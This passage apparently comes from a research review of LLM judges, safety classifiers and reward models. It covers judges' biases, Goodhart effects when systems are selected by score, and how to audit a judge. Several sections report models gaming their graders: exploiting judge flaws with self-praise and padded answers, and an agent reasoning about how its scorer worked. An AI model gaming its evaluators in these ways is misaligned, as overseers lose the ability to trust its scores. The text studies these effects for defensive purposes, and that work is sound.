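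On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement with people was at least 33.8 points higher than its Cohen's kappa, and for one judge the gap was 41.3 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, and agreed with people 84.9% of the time. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement.

Chance seems to explain only about half of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 84.9% on MT-Bench and its kappa of 0.51. The researchers put chance agreement at about one third, so raw agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333), or 0.77. A kappa of 0.51 corresponds to raw agreement of about 67%. The two figures for raw agreement probably differ because the researchers left out comparisons that people had called ties when they calculated raw agreement, but apparently kept them when they calculated kappa. If so, and if a third of the comparisons were ties,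 Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised only about a third of those ties. GPT-5 similarly tended not to answer "ambiguous" in Lee and colleagues' dilemmas.

A judge can also agree with people on a high percentage of items and still be biased in one direction. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had 13 models mark the answers of nine others, and found that judges with high agreement could still give scores very different from people's. Suppose that people call 60 of 100 messages harmless, and that two judges each agree with them on 90 of the messages. A judge that makes five errors in each direction also counts 60 harmless messages, but one that wrongly passes 10 harmful messages counts 70. Thakur and colleagues found that judges tended to be lenient, though again when marking the quality of answers rather than harm.

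A good result on one benchmark does not predict a good result on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the top three on all three benchmarks. This is partly because the judges score similarly on MT-Bench, where their kappas range from 0.38 to 0.51, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench.

### Consistent and wrong

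Repeating a test reveals a judge's random errors but not its systematic ones. For example, a judge that always prefers the first answer will give the same verdicts when the test is repeated.

Two of Norman and colleagues' judges came close to this pattern. On a scale where 1 means perfect repetition, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.988. But when the researchers showed the judges every pair in both orders, the first answer's share of wins differed from one half by 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini, the two largest deviations among the 21 judges. Swapping the answers changed 18.9% of Qwen's verdicts on MT-Bench and 36.7% on JudgeBench. It changed 12.2% of Gemini's verdicts on MT-Bench, which is closer to the average judge's 9.9%.

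Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before anyone relies on a judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Present every pair in both orders, and report how far the first answer's share of wins departs from one half.
3. Run the judge at least three times, with its randomness setting at zero and without reusing stored answers.
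4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If repeatability exceeds 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These checks are easy to run, and a judge that fails them is hardly worth testing further. But none of them tests responsiveness, so a judge of fairness could pass all five and still ignore the facts that make a case unfair.

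Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested responsiveness on scientific claims. Seven judges assessed whether a claim went further than its evidence. Some edits to the claims changed only the wording, while others changed the meaning, for example by turning an improvement "in this basin" into one "in all basins". Human annotators confirmed the direction of the changes in meaning. The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers chose the cut-offs to compare the judges at similar levels of stability. At those settings, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them.

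All seven judges were better at noticing when a claim had been broadened to cover more situations than when the same claim had been made more firmly, for example by removing a hedge such as "may". Nobody knows whether this difference carries over to value terms, but a privacy policy could easily depend on such a small word. For example, a patient who says that the clinic "may" publish her news has given a different instruction from one who says that it "must".

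Norman and colleagues found little sign that judges prefer longer answers, a fault many researchers expect. The correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length stayed below 0.011. They warn against generalising from a single prompt and a single measure of length, and Tapwal and colleagues' small judges did reward padded summaries. A correlation so close to zero is also odd. Chen and colleagues report that simple programs that read only surface features can reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. If length is one of the features that help, a judge that agrees with those votes should also show some correlation with length.

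### Criteria that merge

Breaking a value into separate questions helps only if the judge answers them separately. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, using Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Four judges compared models' answers with those of a baseline model. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The test therefore concerns general quality, and safety is the only value term among the criteria.

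For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation between the scores was above 0.93, where 1 means both criteria give the same ranking. Some of this correlation may be real, because a model that answers correctly will often answer completely too, but it's harder to believe that nearly all the criteria are so closely related. Scoring the criteria one at a time changed the numbers considerably but left the ranking of the models much the same, so separate prompts may not solve the problem.

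Feuer and colleagues then asked how much of the overall verdict the five scores could explain. They fitted the formula

overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + … + b₅ × style + remainder

and a longer version with squares and products of the scores. The share of variance left in the remainder was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and between 52% and 61% for QwQ-32B. For DeepSeek-R1-32B it was 71% when the model reasoned first and about 87% to 91% when it did not.

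DeepSeek's overall verdicts evidently depended mostly on something other than the scores it had just written down, or on chance. The judges had instructions to consider how much each criterion matters for the question at hand, so no single formula could fit every verdict. But if five scores nearly coincide, any set of weights produces nearly the same total, and changing the weights between questions can explain little of the mismatch between scores and verdicts. All four judges are small or old by the standards of 2026, and stronger ones may follow their own scores more closely.

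Suppose uHelp asked such a judge to score members for fairness and for kindness. Nora insists that everybody takes an equal turn, including a man whose mother died last week. Omar lets the man off and gives his tasks to other members without asking them. Most people would call Nora fair but unkind, and Omar kind but not quite fair. A judge whose criteria have merged would give each member about the same score for fairness as for kindness, and would score whichever member made the better general impression higher on both.

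The community's priorities would then hardly matter. Suppose the fairness and kindness scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.93. One community gives fairness a weight of 0.9 and kindness 0.1, while another does the opposite. The two communities' totals would have a correlation of 0.95, so they would rank their members almost identically. If the fairness and kindness scores were uncorrelated, the correlation between the totals would be 0.22. The weights in Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy, or any similar scheme, have their intended effect only if the evaluator can distinguish the values.

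### Safety evaluators and surface features

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges from 2023 and 2024 on the value judgment of which of two chatbot answers is safer. They used 2,303 pairs of answers to requests about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity and two kinds of sexual content. Three people had compared each pair.

The first test paired each answer with a copy that differed only in a surface feature, such as length or polite phrasing, so the right verdict was always a tie. A score of 100 means the judge always called the altered copy safer, and 0 means it showed no net preference. When the altered copy included a polite phrase common in refusals, GPT-4 Turbo scored 97 and GPT-4o scored 83. Command R scored −49, so it mostly preferred the copy without the phrase, while Command R Plus scored close to 0.

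In their second test, which is more like ordinary use, the judge compared answers from two different models. The researchers altered all of one model's answers and measured how its share of wins changed. The polite phrase now changed that share by at most 15 points, presumably because real differences between the answers usually decided which one won. The order of the answers changed it by up to 29 points, and extra length by at most 2. So a model can look safer than its rival because of how it writes, even when it isn't safer.

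The cause is probably the same as for the invented names evaluator's errors. Safe answers often contain apologies and offers of other help, so a judge can score well on ordinary examples by relying on these features. The 11 judges agreed with the human majority on 62% to 71% of pairs, and those with higher agreement were not reliably less sensitive to surface features. The human raters had detailed training that the judges lacked, so some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of safety.

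Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried panels of judges that decide by majority. The best panel combined three models, two of which had opposite position biases. It was much less sensitive than most single judges, but polite phrasing and answer order still affected its decisions.

Classifiers trained specifically for safety have a related weakness. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 chatbot answers, half of which human raters had judged harmful, and had a language model rewrite them in other styles while keeping their content. A person who labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels matched those labels at least 99% of the time. The results below are for the style that affected the classifiers most.

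| Classifier | Sensitivity, original | Sensitivity, rewritten | Specificity, original | Specificity, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 88% | 64% | 78% | 86% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 30% | 90% | 96% |
| WildGuard | 98% | 88% | 88% | 94% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96% | 98% | 88% | 82% |

Each percentage is based on 50 answers, so the changes for Llama Guard 3 are one answer in one column and three in the other. HarmBench's sensitivity fell by 12 answers, which is harder to attribute to chance. In the first three rows, the classifiers caught less of the harmful material and flagged less of the harmless material, so the new style made them more lenient. A lower threshold might restore their sensitivity, but then a threshold that suits one style would be wrong for another, and a forum's messages come in many styles.

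### Twelve wordings of one question

The wording of a judge's prompt can matter as much as the wording of the text the judge evaluates. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 prompts with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. With each prompt, the judge decided whether six models had given harmful answers to 400 test requests. The prompts all contained the same definition of harm but differed in phrasing, in whether they described the judge as an expert, and in whether they asked for a claim-by-claim analysis.

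The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that counted as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. Rephrasing a prompt while keeping its structure and type of introduction changed the share by up to 20.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the six models under test, looked safer than GLM-5 under some prompts and less safe under others. Larger differences between models persisted across prompts, and DeepSeek V3 looked least safe under almost every prompt.

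Most of the variation comes from copyright, the topic of a quarter of the requests. The share of these judged harmful varied by 39.6 points between prompts, which is enough to move a model's overall rate by about 10 points. The other six topics together could move it by less than 3. Zhang suggests that people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. If so, small changes in wording matter most where definitions are vaguest, as they usually are in arguments about fairness or privacy. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which prompt is right.

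### Changed policies, other languages and dialects

Forums in different countries may have different rules, and a judge is supposed to handle this by reading the local policy. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on requests that people had labelled by topic and severity. The labels let them work out the correct verdict under any policy. One altered policy permitted every mention of self-harm and prohibited every mention of sexual content. Another prohibited any mention of a sensitive topic, even a question about where to find help.

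On requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%. With the original policy, they had been about as accurate as with no policy, which suggests that they were relying on an idea of safety they already had. When the researchers replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed every reference to safety, but kept the rest of the definitions, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. They could apply the text, but the word "safe" made them less likely to do so, much as familiar labels did in Mishra and colleagues' shuffled codebooks.

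Judges adapted more readily to explanations of new words than to new policies. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 English requests that contain slang or refer to events after July 2024, and whether each request is safe depends on what the slang or reference means. A short explanation in the prompt raised the average F1 score by 0.06, and an irrelevant explanation did no noticeable harm. Explaining regional expressions in the four other languages brought no consistent benefit, probably because most of the judges could already interpret them.

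That result is weak evidence about languages with less training text. Xiyan Fu and Wei Liu reported in *How Reliable Is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) that five judges often gave different verdicts on the same material in different languages. The average Fleiss' kappa over 25 languages was about 0.3, and the judges were least consistent in languages with little training text. Larger models were not reliably better. Most of the tasks concerned general answer quality, so kappa for judgments of harm could be higher or lower.

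The best-known evidence of dialect bias comes from Maarten Sap and colleagues, who found in 2019 that classifiers trained on common collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The classifiers had learned this from the people who rated the training tweets. When the researchers told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the raters called fewer tweets in African American English offensive. Those classifiers are much simpler than current judges, but the same cause would affect any evaluator that learns from similar labels. A test set in standard English wouldn't reveal the problem, and an average over all users would mostly hide it.

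### Harmless text about sensitive topics

Most messages in a support group for people who have harmed themselves will mention self-harm, and nearly all of those messages are harmless. An evaluator that judges messages by their topic rather than by what people say about it will be wrong about this group far more often than about other users. The constitutional classifiers of 2025 made the same kind of error with legitimate questions about graduate-level chemistry.

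Three of the four classifiers in Eiras and colleagues' study flagged 12% to 22% of the harmless answers in their original style. The fourth, ShieldGemma, flagged 10% but missed half of the harmful answers. Most of these answers come from collections of harmful requests, so the harmless ones probably tend to touch on sensitive topics, and the false-positive rates would be lower for everyday messages.

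To separate the effect of the policy from that of the topic, Alloula and colleagues told the judges that only content about ball sports was unsafe. Most judges applied this rule without error, but the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya misjudged between 15% and 45% of the texts that were harmful in the ordinary sense but unrelated to sport. Llama Guard and another specialised safety model also did poorly. Developers may want a safeguard to resist an absurd policy, since its writer could be trying to disable the safeguard. But the same resistance would stop a newspaper or a support group from getting the exceptions it needs.

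### The critique of judges, and of people

*Reliability without Validity* and the safety studies take human verdicts as the standard, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable* questions. It examines four assumptions behind the use of judges: that they can stand in for people, evaluate capably, handle large volumes of work, and save money. Researchers have mostly defended the first by showing that judges' scores correlate with human ratings, but the paper argues that those ratings may themselves be poor measurements.

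The paper's example is SummEval, a popular collection of summaries rated by people. The raters were given a definition of fluency as the quality of individual sentences. They compared five summaries at a time and scored them from 1 to 5. Three later studies used these ratings to test judges. One gave the judge the same definition with an added remark about "disfluency", one wrote its own definition, and one gave none. The studies used scales that ended at 3, 5, 10 or 100. With such differences, even if a judge's scores correlate with the human ratings, it is unclear exactly what the two have in common. The paper adds that judges often interpret a criterion differently from the instructions, and that they confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance.

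A defender of language-model judges can reply that people make the same errors. Raters misread vague instructions, and psychologists have long known that a good impression in one respect raises people's ratings in others, much as judges merge criteria. The raters in Sap's studies let dialect affect their verdicts before any classifier did. If people and judges share these faults, it is unfair to compare judges with an ideal rater who doesn't exist.

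This is a good reply to someone who wants to go back to human ratings without further checks. It doesn't strengthen the usual evidence for judges, though, because that evidence is agreement with the same faulty ratings. Human raters also have different biases, which partly cancel out in a majority vote, while a company that uses one model for every verdict applies the same biases to every message. Random changes in verdicts do less damage. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's repeated runs, for example, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, but the models' shares of wins moved by less than one percentage point.

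### Which errors have shrunk

Norman and colleagues tested older and newer models from the same companies under the same conditions, with built-in reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum.

| Older and newer judge | Kappa, JudgeBench | Verdicts that change with order, JudgeBench | Verdicts that change with order, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 | 0.49 → 0.61 | 18.1% → 10.5% | 7.8% → 11.4% |
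| GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini | 0.33 → 0.37 | 38.0% → 19.6% | 12.7% → 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.63 → 0.78 | 14.6% → 8.5% | 7.4% → 4.1% |

The newer judges are more accurate on questions with a correct answer, and the order of the answers affects them much less. Swapping the order changed only about 2% of verdicts on JudgeBench for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order of two solutions should matter little to a judge that can solve the maths problem itself, so part of this progress probably reflects improved mathematical ability rather than improved judging.

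Judges have improved much less on MT-Bench, which compares their verdicts with human preferences. The kappas of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 are 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457, and both of the newer OpenAI models in the table are slightly more sensitive to order than the older ones. Disagreement among the human raters may limit how high any judge can score. Judgments of fairness or harm are more like these preferences than like maths problems, so MT-Bench is probably the better guide to how well models make them.

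Length now seems to have little influence on strong judges, both in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's safety comparisons between different models and in the tests of answer quality. Judges are still sensitive to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is less affected by order than its predecessor on both benchmarks, but its estimate of DeepSeek V3's harmful answers nearly tripled from one wording of the prompt to another.

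## What happens to errors when systems are selected by score

Published error rates mostly come from cases that would have existed without the evaluator. For example, a football fan writes a message, and the forum's classifier then scores it. Suppose instead that a program proposes 100 norms for uHelp, an evaluator scores how fair each one would make the community, and the community adopts the norm with the highest score. Even if the evaluator is equally accurate in both settings, its errors in the second influence which norm the community adopts, because a norm it overrates is more likely to win than one it underrates.

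Norm synthesis like Montes and Sierra's selects by score, whether the score comes from a Gini index or a judge. So does best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and an evaluator picks one. Reinforcement learning selects repeatedly. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Forum moderation also becomes a kind of selection if users keep rewording a message until the classifier passes it.

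### The best of 100 norms

In the simplest case, each norm's score is its true value plus an error. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is independent of the value. The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.414. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.508 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning norm's average score is

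2.508 × 1.414 ≈ 3.55

For a norm with a given score, the expected true value is

expected true value = score × variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of error) = score ÷ 2

The winner's true value therefore averages about 1.77, and the other 1.77 is error. Over all 100 norms the errors still average zero. A norm picked at random would average 0, so selecting by score is worthwhile here, but a perfect evaluator would have found a norm worth 2.51 on average.

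*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. In one of its examples, three options are all worth 0, and the estimates of their worth have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to be worth less than its estimate.

If the errors are like this, they are easy to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends Bayesian statistics, which here means halving every score. Halving makes the winner's score an unbiased estimate of its true value but doesn't change which norm wins. The Bayesian correction can change the winner if the evaluator is less reliable about some norms than others, because the less reliable scores then shrink more.

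### Systematic errors and wider searches

Now suppose that one norm in 1,000 has a flaw that causes the evaluator to score it too high. For example, it might lead members to log offers of help that they never fulfill. Such a norm has a true value of −3 but a score of 8.

| Norms considered | Winner's score, random errors only | Winner's true value, random errors only | Winner's true value if 1 norm in 1,000 has the flaw |
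|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −1.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | −3.0 |

When the errors are random, a wider search finds better norms, although the gap between score and true value grows. When the evaluator also has the flaw, a search through 100 norms usually misses it, but a search through 10,000 almost certainly finds it. An ordinary test of the evaluator would give little warning, because the flaw lowers the correlation between score and true value over all norms only from 0.71 to 0.68, and a random sample of 200 norms has an 82% chance of containing no flawed ones.

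Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the strength of this effect depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. If value and error are both normally distributed, the correlation between value and score weakens among the top-scoring options, but extremely slowly. If value is bounded and errors are exponentially distributed, stricter selection eventually stops helping. If errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the value's, the correlation among the top scores turns negative, so stricter selection does harm.

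When an evaluator's errors have thick tails, a high correlation with the true goal over all options gives little protection. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for this case, selecting by scores that correlate with the true goal at 0.99 can do harm when people select less than the top 14% of options. An average error rate doesn't show whether the tails are thick, because the errors that matter are rare in an ordinary sample.

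### Reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. A reward model is a classifier trained on comparisons to predict which answer people prefer. Measuring true quality with people would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised answers against a small model's score and recorded the gold model's score for those answers.

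The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score fitted the formula

gain = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. For the best of n answers, the divergence is log n − (n − 1) ÷ n. The gain peaks at d = a ÷ 2b and is back to zero at twice that distance. If the peak came at the best of 100 answers, for example, the formula would put the zero point at the best of about five million. Reinforcement learning showed a similar rise and fall with a different formula.

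Gao and colleagues point out that random error can't explain the fall, because if independent, normally distributed noise were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the small model's score, as in the first case above. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length when it no longer helps. Larger reward models and more training comparisons reduced the damage. But the gold score also came from a model, so the experiment doesn't measure any difference between that model's scores and what people want.

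### Judges and rubrics as rewards

More recently, engineers have used language-model judges to supply the reward. The judge checks an answer against a rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which Yun He and colleagues saw models write long self-evaluations that fooled such judges.

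Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the answers against the same rubrics. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with this panel on 82.9% of the medical criteria. During training, the reward from GPT-4o-mini rose sharply, while the reward from the panel rose much less and levelled off. Of the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited between one checkpoint and the next, the panel unanimously rejected 39% at first and 65% by the end. For GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to credit an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts.

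A different problem appeared with the stronger judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was on things it should avoid or get right. A judge could therefore apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues call this imbalance a plausible cause of the problem, but their data don't prove it.

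Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, also used GPT-4o-mini's verdicts to reward a model. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers to medical questions from another collection. The share of the rubric that the answers satisfied climbed to 72% according to the training judge, but according to Claude it peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600. On science questions, the share according to Claude fell from about 67% to 46%. These falls could not occur just because Claude was too strict by a constant amount, but they could if its strictness changed with the style of the answers. The answers themselves support Yang and colleagues' interpretation, because late in training they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

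In the experiments above, nobody knew the judge's errors in advance. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known error by adding 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for itself. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus, while the judge's score without the bonus fell or stopped rising. One model scored 42.8 before training on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Training without a bonus raised its score to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

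Models found a planted feature sooner if it already tended to occur in good answers. On instruction-following tasks, they started exploiting the chosen words around step 116 and self-praise, which was more common in bad answers than in good ones, around step 478. If the same holds for value terms, an evaluator's most dangerous shortcuts may be the nearly correct ones, such as treating an apology as a sign of safety.

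Training on a judge's scores does not always lead to decline. In *QUBRIC* (2026), three judges supplied the reward in separate runs and produced similar improvements, although one rewarded longer answers, so more of them reached the length limit. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports gains in document retrieval that held up on three measures independent of the training judge. These experiments, like the less successful ones, concern the quality of answers. It is an open question how quickly a model trained to score well on fairness or privacy would go wrong.

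### Systems that reason about the scorer

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, answers that happened to contain the words that earned the bonus scored higher, and training made such answers more common. The models didn't need any information about the bonus for this to happen. The same drift can happen without training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes loops in which one model revises a text, another judges it, and the score can rise while the quality falls.

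A capable agent can also work out how its scorer operates and act on what it learns. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer worked. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that models might one day manipulate their reward deliberately, and that the formulas in their paper might then fail.

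Drift is gradual because a model has to produce a flawed answer by chance before training can reinforce it. This gives engineers time to notice a widening gap between two evaluators' scores. An agent that reasons about its scorer can find a flaw that none of its earlier answers exploited, so there may be no gradual decline. It can also act on its beliefs about the scorer, even false ones. A tester could therefore distinguish such reasoning from drift by changing what the agent reads about its scorer without changing the scorer itself, since drift alone gives the model no reason to behave differently.

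### Loopholes in hand-written properties

Selecting by score can also exploit flaws in written formulas. The corrected test of give and take in uHelp counts offers of help, so a member can raise her score by offering to babysit at hours when nobody needs it. A search for norms could raise scores on a larger scale by choosing norms that reward every offer. The Gini index stays the same if everyone loses half their wealth, so a program that uses it to maximise equality could make everybody poorer without lowering its score.

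Before running a search, anyone can find both loopholes by asking what the formula leaves out. Closing them may be harder. If uHelp counted only accepted offers, volunteers whom nobody picks would again look like members who never help. With a learned evaluator, engineers usually discover a loophole from the cases that selection produces, and they can't be sure it is the only one.

Even in a readable test, a loophole can go unnoticed if nobody reads the test, and a loophole in a long program can be nearly as hard to find as one in a network. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, says that software tests and other programmed rewards can be exploited too. It cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited such flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version of the same model trained further by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey calls this comparison suggestive because it covers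 a single model family.

### Remedies

Using several evaluators helps to the extent that their errors differ. If uHelp averaged the scores of four evaluators with independent errors, the best of 100 norms would have an average true value of 2.24 instead of 1.77. If all four made the same errors, that value would stay at 1.77. Mahmoud and colleagues' results give some reason to expect shared errors, because the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the two made each kind of mistake in nearly the same proportions.

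The way judges' scores are combined also affects how well the trained model does. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained models with five judges, separately and together, in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*. Simply averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best single judge. Giving confident judges more weight and leaving out answers on which the judges disagreed strongly did better than any single judge, both on HealthBench and on a science test with known answers. The science result is more convincing because it doesn't depend on another judge's opinion.

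A held-out evaluator, which takes no part in the selection, can show when to stop. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, somebody who watched only the training judge's scores would have continued past step 240, when Claude's grades began to fall. Claude cost at least 20 times as much per word as the training judge, so they used it only at intervals. The held-out evaluator also needs a different question from the one used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel rated the trained model favorably when it used the training rubric, and detected the decline only when it graded without that rubric. If engineers repeatedly choose the version that the held-out evaluator scores highest, they start selecting for its errors too.

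Limiting the search is easy but gives up some real improvement. In the example with only random errors, considering 100 norms instead of 10,000 lowers the winner's true value from 2.72 to 1.77. With the flawed norms, the same limit raises it from −3.0 to 1.3. In reinforcement learning, engineers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that this worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that such a penalty can succeed when large errors are rare enough, but that with thick-tailed errors some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. Large errors appeared to be rare enough in the reward models they examined, but they warn that this may not be true of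 future ones.

Yang and colleagues limit the search differently, by leaving a random part of the rubric out of the reward at each step so that no shortcut is rewarded every time. Leaving out about half of the criteria reduced the fall on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training, which more directly addresses the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

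Fresh human labels are most useful on the cases that selection picks. In the search through 10,000 norms, about ten have the flaw, and they all score 8. Almost all of the ten highest-scoring norms would therefore probably be flawed, whereas a random sample of 200 would probably include no flawed norms. The engineers could then retrain the evaluator on what they found and search again. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score in proportion to log k. They derived this from their formula under simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

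People can be fooled too. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The raters for uHelp would therefore need to find out whether members had kept their offers, which they could not learn from the evaluator's score or the log of offers.

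## How to audit a learned evaluator

Suppose a health insurer's chat assistant holds 10,000 conversations in a month, and a language-model judge flags 1,200 transcripts for privacy violations. The insurer wants to know how many violations there really were, which kinds of conversation the judge gets wrong, and whether it can rely on the judge next month. To find out, an auditor compares the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on some of the transcripts and tests the judge on cases she writes herself.

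### The use of the verdicts and the written standard

The auditor first asks what the insurer will do with the verdicts. If the insurer only publishes a monthly total, a false flag and a miss cancel out in the count. If staff investigate every flag, a false flag wastes perhaps five minutes, while a miss may leave a customer unaware that a stranger has learned her diagnosis.

If the judge gives probabilities, these costs also determine the threshold. Flagging a transcript is worthwhile when the probability of a violation is above

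cost of a false flag ÷ (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. The insurer should decide how much worse a miss is before seeing any error rates, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever rates it finds.

Next the auditor writes down the standard, which might read: "The assistant violates privacy if it tells anyone something about an identifiable customer without that customer's authorisation, except in an emergency." She dates this text and gives the same version to the raters and the judge, so that they don't disagree simply because they had different instructions.

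### Drawing the transcripts

A random sample shows how well the judge does on ordinary conversations, but it contains few violations. If 9% of conversations violate privacy, 600 random transcripts include about 54 violations, too few to measure sensitivity well. The auditor therefore adds rare and borderline cases, for example from complaints, and reports the results on them separately.

She can also sample the flagged transcripts at a higher rate, but then she has to weight the results. Suppose she labels 300 of the 1,200 flagged transcripts and finds 187 violations, and labels 300 of the 8,800 unflagged ones and finds 6. Each flagged transcript in her sample stands for 4 in the whole month, and each unflagged one for about 29. The judge therefore caught about 748 violations and missed about 176, which gives a sensitivity of 81%. Without the weights, she would calculate 187 out of 193, or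 97%.

### Independent labels

Human raters should label the transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts, and they need a "maybe" option for cases with more than one reasonable answer. A model's labels are a poor substitute. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports agreement on 54 test cases about code quality, but human experts scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so most of the reported agreement is with a model, as the paper acknowledges.

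The auditor also leaves out any transcripts the insurer used to adjust the judge's prompt, because the judge will probably do better on those than on new ones. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) states a similar condition for the statistical corrections described below, which are valid only if the model's predictions are independent of the labelled data.

### Replacing a rater

The insurer may hope that the judge can replace its raters in later months. To test whether it can, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with each rater in turn. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 cases. The tester then sets one rater aside and checks whether that rater or the judge agrees more with the others. Raw agreement with the majority doesn't show whether the judge can replace a rater, because individual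 raters disagree with the majority too.

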